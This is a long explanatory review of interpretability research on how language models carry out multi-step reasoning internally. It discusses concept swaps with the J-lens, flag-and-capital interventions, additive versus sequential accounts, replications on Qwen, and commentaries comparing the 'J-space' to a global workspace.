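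A weak match can have several causes. For number words, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small whole numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't line up with the words for those numbers. In either case, the model could still be using the number even though the swap misses it.

Names with several tokens cause a similar problem. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, it said "Russian". Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, didn't change the answer. Swapping the template lens vectors for the whole names changed it to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Across 112 pairs of concepts, J-lens swaps worked much less often when the names had several tokens, but template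 lens swaps did not get worse.

Some swaps may still fail because the model uses a shortcut. If it can get from Dallas to Austin directly, replacing Texas may not change the answer. A swap can also fail because the direction was poorly chosen, and we can't tell which happened from the failure alone. The success rate is therefore better treated as a lower bound on how often the concept can influence the answer than as an estimate of how often the model relies on it.

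Whether a swap changes the answer can also depend on its position. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, describe an experiment by Zahedi and colleagues with questions that require identifying a city's state or country and then its capital. The state or country was readable both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city's name changed the answer more often. By the end of the prompt, the model may already have used the concept and kept a readable copy. Position can't explain the failures above, since Gurnee and colleagues swapped at every position.

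### Changing the country behind a flag

Huang and Wang ran their own interventions on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed the open model Qwen3-VL-8B a Canadian flag and asked for the capital of the country it represents. The prompt doesn't include the word "Canada", so the model has to recognise the flag before it can answer "Ottawa". Huang and Wang don't count recognising the flag as a hop.

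They first swapped the single words "Canada" and "Australia". The answer changed to "Australia" when the question asked which country the flag represents, but remained "Ottawa" when it asked for the capital. On its own, the second result might suggest that the model goes straight from the flag to the capital.

Huang and Wang got a different result with a broader intervention. They represented each country with up to 25 word directions, chosen to reproduce the difference between its activation and those for other flags. The set for Canada included "Canadian" and "maple" as well as "Canada". They then ran the model on an Australian flag with the same question and copied that run's values along both countries' directions into the Canadian run. The model answered "Canberra", so the single-word swap probably missed much of what the model uses to represent the country.

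The effect depends on which directions are used, not only how many. In tests with 50 flags, five well-chosen directions per country redirected nearly every capital answer, while about eight directions for spellings, translations and other forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half.

This method copies values from a run in which the model is working out Australia's capital, so it could copy some information about "Canberra" along with the country. Huang and Wang kept the names of capitals out of the sets, but the directions for other words may overlap with those for capitals. They also edited every layer of the model's language part in this test, including layers where the other run might already have computed "Canberra". A swap is less prone to this problem because it only exchanges strengths within the original run.

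They also used the method to change several facts about a country. When they replaced Ireland with Tunisia, the model's answer for the capital changed from Dublin to Tunis, and its answer for the currency code changed from EUR to TND. Four of the six answers changed as intended, but the internet domain and the telephone calling code did not. In the larger test, copying the entire activation produced the intended answer to every kind of question, so the selected directions must have left out something the model uses for those facts.

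### Is the country necessary for the answer?

A model that changes its answer when the country changes may still have other ways to get the original answer. To test this, Huang and Wang asked for the capital again with a plain grey image in place of the flag. They used only questions that the model answered correctly with the flag and wrongly with the grey image.

Copying the country's values along sets of 35 directions from the flag run into the grey run restored the right capital in about 85% of cases. But copying the grey run's values into the flag run left most of the original answers unchanged. The answer changed in both tests in only 15% of cases.

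The rest of the activation may therefore also support the answer, perhaps through another path or through parts of the country's representation that the 35 directions miss. In a comparison of nine models from three families, using sets of 25 directions, the larger models depended less on the selected directions. If the same is true of text-only models, removing a concept may become a less informative test as they grow, but replacing it will remain useful.

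### Adding a step after the capital

Huang and Wang also tested 40 questions that required a further step, such as naming the administrative region or main airport of the country's capital. For a question about the region, replacing Canada with Greece changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The step from capital to region may not have been latent, though, because the model wrote the capital's name first and could use the written word "Athens" to find Attica.

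A question about an airport code gives the model no such help. Replacing Denmark with Jamaica changed the answer from "CPH", the code for Copenhagen, to "SIN", the code for Singapore, instead of the correct "KIN", the code for Jamaica's capital, Kingston.

Changing the country redirected some of the 40 answers, and the sets of 25 directions again worked better than forms of the country's name. Changing the capital's directions along with the country's raised the success rate for every set. If the model always worked out the capital from the country, changing the country completely should have been enough, so either the directions captured only part of how the model represents the country, or some information about the original capital reached the answer by another route.

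## Are the steps carried out in order or in parallel?

Replacing a model's internal representation of Canada with that of Australia can change the capital it names from Ottawa to Canberra. This could happen because the model identifies the country first and then looks up its capital. It could also happen because the model represents a country and its capital so similarly that changing one also changes the other, even if it never uses the country as a step.

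Nanda considers the parallel account in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited to its paper on the J-space. On this account, for the prompt about the capital of the country that makes champagne, a general direction for Frenchness plus a direction for capitals would give "Paris", and Frenchness plus a direction for countries would give "France". The model would not compute either from the other.

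### How associations could add up to "Paris"

A toy example shows how this could work. Suppose an activation has only four numbers, which stand for French, Japanese, country and capital. The output step reads words along these directions:

France = (1, 0, 1, 0)

Paris = (1, 0, 0, 1)

Japan = (0, 1, 1, 0)

Tokyo = (0, 1, 0, 1)

"Champagne" adds (1, 0, 0, 0) to the activation and "capital city" adds (0, 0, 0, 1), which makes (1, 0, 0, 1). Each word's score is its vector's dot product with this activation. Paris gets 2, France and Tokyo get 1 each, and Japan gets 0, so the model answers "Paris".

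Now suppose that the word "country" adds 0.5 to the third number, and that the contribution from "capital city" arrives a few layers after the others. The activation is (1, 0, 0.5, 0) at first, which gives France 1.5 and Paris 1. Later it is (1, 0, 0.5, 1), which gives France 1.5 and Paris 2. A lens would show "France" first and "Paris" second, although no layer has retrieved any information about France. Biran and colleagues found that the intermediate concept became readable at an earlier layer than the answer, but, as this example shows, that result is compatible with both accounts.

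Swaps are a better test. Exchanging France for Japan changes the activation by Japan − France, and exchanging Paris for Tokyo changes it by Tokyo − Paris. Both differences equal (−1, 1, 0, 0), so either swap turns (1, 0, 0, 1) into (0, 1, 0, 1), and the model answers "Tokyo". The two swaps therefore work equally well at the same layers in a purely additive model, whereas the France swap should start working earlier in a sequential one.

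A model also can't answer every kind of question by addition alone. A cow has four legs and walks on two toes per foot, while a chicken has two legs and four toes per foot. Suppose "cow", "chicken", "legs" and "toes" each contribute a fixed amount to the lead of "4" over "2". The lead must be positive for cow + legs and chicken + toes, so the four amounts must sum to more than zero. But it must be negative for cow + toes and chicken + legs, so the same four amounts must sum to less than zero. No amounts satisfy both conditions, so a model that gets all four answers right must do something besides adding, though it could have memorised the four combinations.

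Questions about capitals are much easier for an additive mechanism to answer, because "French" and "capital" together identify one city. They are also among the most common examples in research on two-hop questions.

### Which swap takes effect first?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the spider prompt, the first swap would exchange "spider" for "ant" and the second "8" for "6". They applied each swap at different ranges of layers and recorded how far it moved the model towards the new answer. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer.

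If the model hasn't computed "8" yet, neither "8" nor "6" is strongly represented, so swapping them has little effect. The gap therefore suggests that some layers represent the spider but not yet its number of legs. It also counters the concern that the vector for "ant" carries a trace of "6", because if it did, both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

The comparison covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, so it doesn't show how the model answered the questions where swaps failed. The two swaps may also have taken effect together on some questions, which a median wouldn't show. The comparison is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 often uses the intermediate concept before it has the answer, but weaker evidence about any particular question.

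### A calculation with two hidden results

Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because each result depends on the one before. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it completed correctly with 49. To get there in the usual order, the model has to compute two results that it doesn't write down:

4 + 17 = 21

21 × 2 = 42

42 + 7 = 49

None of the three values appeared in the J-lens readout in roughly the first third of the network. They then rose in rank together until about 71% of the way through the model's depth, where they separated and 21 ranked first. The value 42 ranked first about 8 percentage points later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

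The order in which the J-lens shows the values might be unrelated to how the model uses them. To check, Gurnee and colleagues changed each value without using the lens. To change the first result from 21 to 30, for example, they averaged the model's activations over many prompts in which the first result was 30, subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the activation at a single layer. They then measured whether the model now preferred 67, the answer that follows from 30.

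Replacing 21 changed the answer only at around layer 71. Replacing 42 changed it at around layer 79, and replacing 49 changed it only in the last few layers. The J-lens showed each value at these same depths.

Changing 21 after layer 71 has no effect, which suggests that the model has already used the value by then. If 21 contributed to the answer as one association among several, changing it at these later layers should still affect the answer. The lack of an effect at earlier layers is less surprising, because the difference between the averages probably contains little information about the result before the model has computed it.

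Another experiment used the same calculation on Sonnet 4.5, with swaps at every token position in the upper half of the network:

| Swap | What the model would then calculate | New top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The number 63 led to different answers depending on which value it replaced. We would expect this if later layers perform the remaining operations on whatever value they receive. A link between 63 and one particular answer can't explain it.

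The third swap also shows that the model's steps differ from the written ones. The model seems to combine "times" and "2" into a single operation, doubling, before applying it to 21. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. Swapping the 7 made the expected answer more likely but didn't make it the most likely one.

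Numbers the model has computed, such as 21 and 42, may be represented more clearly in the J-space than numbers it has only read. This may help explain the earlier result that swapping number words taken straight from the prompt never changed the answer at normal strength.

### Why Nanda is persuaded

Nanda doubts that adding associations explains Claude's answers, mainly because in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept was much more effective than swapping the answer. The same result is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the vectors for France and Paris merely point in similar directions, so swapping France roughly swaps Paris too.

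Nanda also finds the arithmetic results convincing, because the three values become readable in separate bands of layers and in the predicted order. The same bands appear without the lens, which rules out many ways the result could be spurious. Nanda's one reservation is about how sharply the bands divide, since Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and several others probably lie between neighbouring points on their graph.

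The prompt about repeating or switching a choice is even harder to explain by association. The model represented "repeat" or "switch" at the full stop at the end of the user's message, before it had to reply with A or B. Nanda sees no reason why a network that was only predicting the next word would represent a strategy there, and has basically no good alternative explanation.

Nanda is less sure about the experiment in which English words changed a Chinese answer, because the English and Chinese words for "big" probably have similar vectors that differ mostly in which language they represent.

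Nanda expected something like this before seeing the paper, and says it therefore took less evidence to be convinced. The expectation is based on how transformers work. A model that solves (3 + 4) × 2 in one forward pass most naturally computes 7 on the way, and has to keep it in the residual stream for later layers.

### The replication on Qwen

Nanda also repeated some of the experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They built a J-lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000, since Anthropic's tests suggest 25 is enough, and wrote new test questions that suited a weaker model. They replicated several of the paper's findings, including those on multilingual prompts and misspelled words.

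The findings that matter most for the order of steps did not replicate. On two-hop questions, swapping the answer directly turned out to "strictly dominate" swapping the intermediate concept, which had a weak effect that at first looked like a successful replication. On some of the prompts Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well, as the additive account predicts. The arithmetic and poetry experiments did not replicate at all.

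Nanda thinks the two-hop questions were too easy. They were limited to questions Qwen could answer without writing out its reasoning, and many involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may differ by a simple "capital" direction. For arithmetic and poetry, Nanda suspects that the experiments contained a mistake or that the model wasn't capable enough.

These explanations are plausible, but the timing evidence still depends on Anthropic's models. If Nanda is right about the easy questions, the additive account also describes some of what Qwen does. A model could add associations for France and Paris and still need to look up facts in order when adding associations doesn't give the answer.

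### When the answer appears before the steps

Much of the evidence for ordered steps comes from two-hop questions, some of it from networks that researchers trained on such questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes one such network, in which the logit lens showed strong evidence of the intermediate concept at the position of the first relation by layer 5. The second hop began only after that.

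Liu and colleagues studied longer chains in two ordinary pretrained models, GPT-J (2021, 28 layers) and Llama 3 8B (2024, 32 layers). They took questions with two to four hops from the MQuAKE benchmark and kept those where a model answered both the full question and each individual hop correctly. They then used Patchscopes, the method that gets a model to describe its own activation, to look for the first layer at which each concept became readable.

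If the model works through the hops in order, the first intermediate concept should appear at a lower layer than the final answer. The table compares the two layers, with the first intermediate concept read at the end of the question's subject and the answer read at the last token.

| Model | Hops | Average first layer for the first intermediate concept | Average first layer for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
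| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer became readable at an earlier layer than the first intermediate concept. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They found it in individual questions as well as in the averages, and more often as the number of hops grew. At the last token, the whole four-hop chain appeared in reverse order. The answer became readable at about layer 4 on average, followed by the third intermediate concept at layer 6, the second at layer 13 and the first at layer 19.

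Liu and colleagues explain this by proposing that the lower layers recall many related facts at once and the higher layers pick out the one the question asks for. Recall happens at the subject, where each layer can build on the last, and also at later tokens, where the words so far may suggest the answer directly. They compare this early suggestion to intuition. The early suggestion can't affect recall at the subject, because a token can't attend to later tokens, but it can influence the final choice. On this view, the sequence that other researchers found is just the most likely path through a broader process of recall.

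Researchers tested whether the early activations matter by replacing them, one at a time, with activations from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early activations at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than replacing those at the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacing early activations at the last few tokens had much less effect than replacing those at the subject.

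Llama 3 is the clearest case of the answer becoming readable before an intermediate concept, but its early activations at the end of the question had little effect on the answer. In GPT-J, where these activations had a strong effect, the answer became readable after the first intermediate concept at every chain length. An early answer in Llama 3 may therefore be mostly a by-product, with little influence on the answer the model writes.

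The choice of questions may also favour direct associations. Llama 3 8B answered 275 of the four-hop questions correctly and got 397 wrong despite answering their single hops correctly. In Greenblatt's tests, much stronger models were at or near chance on four hops. MQuAKE's questions must be much easier, probably in part because many of them have shortcuts. A model that has learned a direct link between question and answer can produce the answer without first computing the intermediate concepts.

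Patchscopes is also least reliable in the lowest layers. Liu and colleagues warn that its output there can contain the right name by accident, but they report that the four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remained after they filtered out suspicious cases. Neither model showed an inversion on two-hop questions, so their findings don't contradict the timing results for Claude, but they do mean we can't assume that a longer chain repeats the same process.

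### Several candidates at once

A model can also carry out the steps in order without settling on a single intermediate concept. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, asked Llama 2 13B for the first letter of the colour of a common banana. In the middle layers, the logit lens showed "yellow" along with colours such as "brown" and "green". At around layer 30 of 40, letters replaced the colours, ranked in much the same order as their colours had been.

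They tested the idea on 6,547 questions about facts that depend on a celebrity's birthplace, such as the country's calling code. For each type of question, they used the scores of 117 countries in a middle layer to predict the scores of the possible answers in the last layer. The prediction was a fixed weighted sum:

answer scores = Q × country scores

Q is a table of weights that depends on the type of question but not on the celebrity. From about two-thirds of the way through the models, these sums explained more than half of the variation in the answer scores on average, and 86% for the first digit of the calling code in Llama 2 13B. In the middle layers, the countries' scores also predicted the final answer better, on average, than the answers' own scores did.

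Suppose a model is unsure where someone was born and gives Japan a weight of 0.4, France 0.3 and Greece 0.3. Their calling codes are 81, 33 and 30. If the model chose the most likely country before looking up the code, the first digit of its answer would be 8. If every country contributed in proportion to its weight, the first digit would be 3, because France and Greece have a combined weight of 0.6.

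The method still worked, though less accurately, when Shalev and colleagues asked about 100 invented people. Weights fitted to real celebrities explained more than 30% of the variation on average, and 61% for calling codes in Llama 2 13B. The model can't have memorised an invented person's calling code. It seems to have inferred some likely countries, perhaps from the name, and used them as it would real information.

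This is parallel in the sense that several countries are active at once, but it still has two stages, with countries before answers, so it doesn't support the claim that the model skips the intermediate step. It also doesn't prove that the second stage depends on the first. In the toy example, the scores for France and Paris rise and fall together because both contain Frenchness, and a weighted sum could predict one from the other. Shalev and colleagues did not change the countries to see whether the answers changed too, and they say their results do not show direct causality.

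### No sign of the intermediate concept

Researchers sometimes can't find an intermediate concept at all. Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B, using only questions for which the model got each hop and the combination right. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite showed up clearly before the Spanish word. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director didn't show up before the year.

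Each question's score was the best rank that the intermediate concept reached at any layer. In 82% of cases, the concept either ranked first or second at some layer or never reached the top ten. This split suggests two distinct ways of answering instead of one process that is sometimes harder to read. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the concept was visible (r² = 0.22), so the model could answer correctly either way.

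How visible the intermediate concept was depended strongly on the kind of task. In some tasks, a single fixed mapping takes every input to its answer, much as adding "capital" to the French, Japanese or Canadian direction gives the right city in the additive account. Khandelwal and Pavlick call such a mapping a translation. For each task, they fitted one from the input's initial vector to the direction of the answer's first token, then tested it on new examples. The better it worked, the less visible the intermediate concept was (r² = 0.65). Results were similar in four other models.

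This finding is the best evidence that something like the additive account is true of some questions. It also suggests that we should expect this when training has arranged the vectors so that the model can reach the answer in one step. However, the finding is a correlation across a fairly small number of tasks, in models with at most 13 billion parameters.

There are other possible explanations for why the directors did not appear in the logit lens results. The logit lens may have missed them, although Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a form of Patchscopes and with interventions. The answer may also be easier to predict than it looks. Llama 3 splits a year such as 1942 into "194" and "2", so the first token gives only the decade, and a film's period already considerably narrows down when its director was born.

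Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts may also have encouraged direct answers. Each prompt gave ten examples of inputs and outputs without naming the relations between them, so the word "director" didn't appear. The researchers left the relations out deliberately, to avoid pushing the model towards working in steps. Ordinary questions may push it that way because they name the relations.

### One model, more than one route

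The sequential and parallel accounts can both be true of the same model, since it may use different routes for different questions or several routes for the same question. Llama 3 3B shows the intermediate concept for one kind of task but not for another. Claude 3.5 Haiku used a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas. For the Claude 4.5 models, the evidence for ordered steps is strong in the arithmetic example and good for many two-hop facts. For smaller open models on familiar facts, addition or a memorised link often explains the answer at least as well as ordered steps do.

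*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) measures the contributions of two routes that a model can use at once to answer questions that depend on a stated time. It compares the effect of each route alone with the effect of both together. The two separate effects added up to nearly the joint effect, and on most questions either route could support the answer alone. The balance between the routes varied by question, partly depending on the relation involved, and different models tended to rely more on the same route for a given question. Together, the two routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the full effect, depending on the model.

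The same comparison would also work for standard two-hop questions, which differ from these. In the Dallas example, researchers would leave only the path through Texas intact, then only the direct path, and compare the results with those of the unmodified model.

The timing of the two swaps, reported separately for each question, is the most useful measurement so far for telling whether a single route has steps. If a model looks up some facts in order and adds up associations for others, we'd expect a timing gap on some questions and none on others. Crossed questions, like the ones about cows and chickens, could then rule out pure addition, provided the researchers had also removed memorised combinations.

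The order in which concepts become readable is much less useful, and the methods disagree about it partly because they cover different layers. The early answers that Liu and colleagues found in Llama 3 appear about 13% of the way through the network. The J-lens is informative mainly in the middle layers, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists among the method's main limitations. If Claude also forms a quick guess in its lowest layers, the J-lens would probably miss it, and the ordered steps that the J-lens shows in the middle layers could be a slower second route to the same answer.

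## Which tasks depend on these intermediate concepts?

A swap can change the answer to one question without affecting another task, even when both need the same information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses such differences to identify which tasks rely on the J-space, the part of an activation made up of a few J-lens word directions.

### Naming a language and writing in it

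In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight short prose passages, each in a language that is obvious from the text but never named. They asked the model to name the language, answer a question that depends on the language (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. At the tokens of the question, they swapped the J-lens direction for the true language with the one for another language.

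When researchers swapped the intermediate concept "Spanish" for "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for an author, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello", and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Across the eight passages, the model's responses to the first two kinds of task followed the swap on essentially every trial, while its responses to the other two kinds hardly changed.

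The language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four tasks, so its presence doesn't show whether the model is using it.

A model that continues a passage can take the language directly from the passage's words, which the swap doesn't alter. The same words are available when the question asks for an author, but there the model answered according to the swapped language. This contrast is the most informative part of the experiment. The language-switch test is weaker because its passage was in Spanish with one French sentence, and a swap only exchanges the strengths of the two languages. An activation that contained both languages still contains both after the swap, so "yes" remains the natural answer.

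### Counting the characters in a line

To break lines in the right place, a model has to keep track of how long they are. In a second experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read eleven passages divided into lines. It had to continue the passage with suitable line breaks, say how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number. The swap replaced every number in the forties with the number twenty higher. For one of the passages, the results were:

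| Task | Numbers in the J-lens readout | Result without the swap | Result with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Lines break at about the right column | No change |
| Give the number of characters | At 20 token positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other passages followed the same pattern. (An exact shift would have changed 46 to 66, so the swap moved the count into the right range but wasn't perfectly precise.)

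The failed swap in the first row adds little evidence beyond the empty readout, because a swap can have little effect when neither number is strongly present. But the model broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have represented the line length in some form outside the J-space. It represented the number in the J-space only when a question required it.

The question about the first letter is effectively a two-hop question, with 46 as the intermediate concept:

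r₁(line) = 46

r₂(46) = F

The number appears at more positions here, where the model never writes it, than when the model has to report it. The J-space therefore probably holds more than the words the model is about to write.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern with grammar and style. Given a sentence that called for an adjective, the model predicted "unacceptable" as the next word, but "adjective" didn't appear in the readout. When the model was asked for the part of speech instead, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same text. Given a passage in British spelling, the model predicted "colour" as the next word, but the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions. When the model was asked for the dialect, the name appeared at several.

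A further test suggests that the model can store two versions of the same property. The researchers showed it JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose in the J-lens readout, but a separate measure of the programming language, with its J-space part removed, stayed close to its normal value, though real Python code did move it. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly moved the measure of tense, while the word "past" ranked far down in the J-lens readout.

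### Removing the ten strongest directions

Each of these experiments changed one concept. To see what else depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed much of its content at once. At every token position, across a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens directions and set the activation's component along each to zero. In the earlier example with three numbers, (3, 0.5, 2), removing the "spider" direction would leave (0, 0.5, 2). Unlike a swap, this ablation doesn't replace the concepts it removes. They tested light, medium and heavy ablations, each covering a different range of layers.

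Removing the word that the model is about to write would change its answer, so the researchers did not remove any word that was among the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run. In the spider prompt, this rule would protect "8" at the last position, but it would protect "spider" only if that word was also among the ten.

Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly without ablation and almost none with heavy ablation. On ordinary text, the model's predictions changed much less at most positions. Where they changed, the right word often depended on something the text implied, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name or the historical setting of a speech. The ablated model still wrote fluently, but its continuation was more generic.

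The researchers also tested fourteen tasks. Even heavy ablation had almost no effect on five of them: judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, answering multiple-choice questions, finding an answer in a supplied text, and picking the odd one out. On seven others, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 performed well below an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. These were two-hop questions, trivia, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher.

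In the last two tasks, the model solved the same school mathematics problems, either answering directly or writing out its steps first. Ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps store intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

The ablation might have damaged the model's ability to produce answers instead of the reasoning behind them, which could also explain why performance held up on five tasks and dropped on seven. The five tasks only required the model to choose a label or an option, or copy words from the prompt, while the seven usually required it to produce its own words. The ablation spares likely next words, but this only partly prevents the problem. The eventual answer to a trivia question may be active in the J-space at an earlier position without being a likely next word there,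 and the ablation would then remove it.

The mathematics results are harder to explain this way. Ablation harmed written solutions less than direct answers, even though written solutions require the model to produce far more text. Of these comparisons, this one is the best evidence that ablation removes something the model needs for steps it doesn't write out.

As a control, the researchers removed random directions over the same layers as in the medium ablation and compared the effects on two-hop questions and ordinary text. This kind of control is most useful when it disturbs the activations as much as the real ablation does, because removing the strongest J-lens directions probably changes the activations more than removing random ones. The paper uses this stricter control in a related experiment on how models describe experiences. Disturbances of equal size left the descriptions close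 to normal, while removing the J-space directions made them much more detached. On the fourteen tasks, the paper compares the ablated model only with the intact Sonnet and Haiku models.

### Flexible and automatic processing

Gurnee and colleagues explain these differences by distinguishing flexible from automatic processing. In flexible processing, the model has to pass an intermediate result to whichever operation the prompt requires. For example, the model might need the language of a passage to name an author, a currency or a greeting, so it helps to represent that language in a form that many parts of the network can use. Processing is automatic when a well-practised computation can use the information directly, as in continuing Spanish text or breaking a line.

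On this account, two-hop questions depend on the J-space because the second hop could be almost anything. Once the model has identified the spider, it might need to recall how many legs spiders have, what they eat or what they are called in French.

However, the distinction could become circular. According to the paper, "automatic" in a language model could be defined as not depending on the J-space. Under that definition, it is trivially true that automatic tasks don't need the J-space, so no experiment could show otherwise.

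The paper gives recalling a single fact as an example of an automatic task, but ablation damaged performance on trivia questions. Perhaps many trivia questions require more than one step, or perhaps producing a fact is different from recognising it among several options. But if researchers can relabel a task after seeing the result, the distinction between automatic and other tasks doesn't predict which tasks ablation will damage.

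The definition also does not distinguish gaps in the lens from properties of the task. Questions on which swaps of number words never worked at normal strength would count as automatic, even if the J-lens misses the directions that the model uses for small numbers. Likewise, the first addition in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 would count as automatic because it seems to take place outside the J-space, while the doubling that follows would count as flexible.

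The language and line-length experiments avoid this circularity because the researchers chose tasks for which the distinction seemed clear beforehand, and the results could have contradicted it. The swap might have changed the language of the continuation or left the author unchanged. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether any given task will use the J-space, and they don't know how general their criterion is.

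### Tests borrowed from research on people

A better way to avoid the circularity is to classify tasks by standards that are independent of the J-space. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache suggested some in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), a commentary that Anthropic invited.

One suggestion comes from research on conditioning, in which a person or animal learns that one event predicts another. This learning can happen without awareness when the two events overlap, but seems to require awareness when they are separated by a second or two. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed a version for Claude, in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, every sequence that starts with "violin" ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the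 last word when the gap was long, but not when there was no gap.

This is useful evidence because the length of the gap is fixed before anyone looks at the J-space. But it doesn't test two-hop reasoning directly, because the task only requires remembering a link between two words.

Another suggestion comes from experiments with people, who need more deliberate control to avoid an answer that comes easily to mind than to give it. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 prompts that imply a concept without naming it. One describes a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country described or a different one.

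Removing the "France" direction at 38% to 54% of the model's depth hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it made the model fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid naming France. Removing the direction for a different concept of the same kind raised the failure rate much less. At 75% to 92% of the depth, removing the "France" direction made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks.

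The result fits the idea that deliberate control depends on the J-space, but it complicates the division into two kinds of task. Naming an implied country is a report, so it should depend on the J-space, yet the model could still do it after the earlier ablation. The tasks that need a concept's direction seem to vary from layer to layer.

### The global workspace comparison

The idea of a workspace comes from a theory of human cognition that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without awareness, such as recognising faces or keeping the body upright. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all of these processes can use it, including those for speech and planning. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neural version of the theory.

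They see many similarities with the J-space. The model can report what is in it, its capacity is limited, and deliberate reasoning depends on it more than routine processing does. Many parts of the network can also use its contents. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, feedforward blocks amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. They also identified a small group of attention heads that are especially good at copying J-space content between token positions.

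When the researchers switched off these heads, the model's next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. But the model became much worse at detecting a thought they had implanted in its activations, reporting it in 9% of trials instead of 54%. Switching off the random heads didn't reduce detection. These heads matter for some uses of the J-space, but the researchers didn't test whether they carry the intermediate concept in a two-hop question.

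Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences between the brain and Claude. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops between regions, while information in a forward pass moves only from lower layers to higher ones. They note that successive layers may do some of the work of these loops, and that the model can feed its output back in by writing more tokens. Their theory also predicts specialised neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions across the same units that carry everything else. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of past events.

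Two other gaps narrowed while they were writing. In people, information seems to enter the workspace all at once or not at all, and they wrote in their first draft that nobody had shown this for the J-space. The later experiment with blended country names partly fills that gap, because activations switched sharply from one country to the other. They had also asked whether two tasks would compete for space. When the model had to solve a sum silently while copying a sentence, the answer ranked among the top five words in the J-lens readout in 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when the model also had to keep another concept in mind. The capacity is therefore limited, but it isn't clear that the limit resembles the human one.

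Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in the theory, and some of these experiments grew out of their exchanges with Anthropic. They also hold that information entering such a workspace is all there is to being conscious of it. That claim is much more controversial than the experimental results, and the evidence about intermediate concepts doesn't depend on it.

### One workspace or many separate routes?

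In another invited commentary, Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some of Claude's representations are unusually available for Claude to reason with and report. They are less sure that these representations belong to a single connected system. Some might be available because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for creative writing, with separate mechanisms for each. The J-lens could find both kinds, because both affect what the model may say later.

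The way the J-lens works could also explain part of the evidence for sharing. It selects directions with large effects on later output, so it isn't surprising if they influence many parts of the network. The scores for the attention heads are averages, so each head may carry only some of the J-space or copy it imperfectly. The capacity estimate may also be too low, because the J-lens has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write.

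Butlin and colleagues also point out that the original theory requires specialised modules that receive everything in the workspace. The paper offers no evidence that Claude has such modules, and nobody has yet explained how a concept gets into the J-space. Butlin and colleagues don't object to the term "global workspace", but they don't consider the case conclusive.

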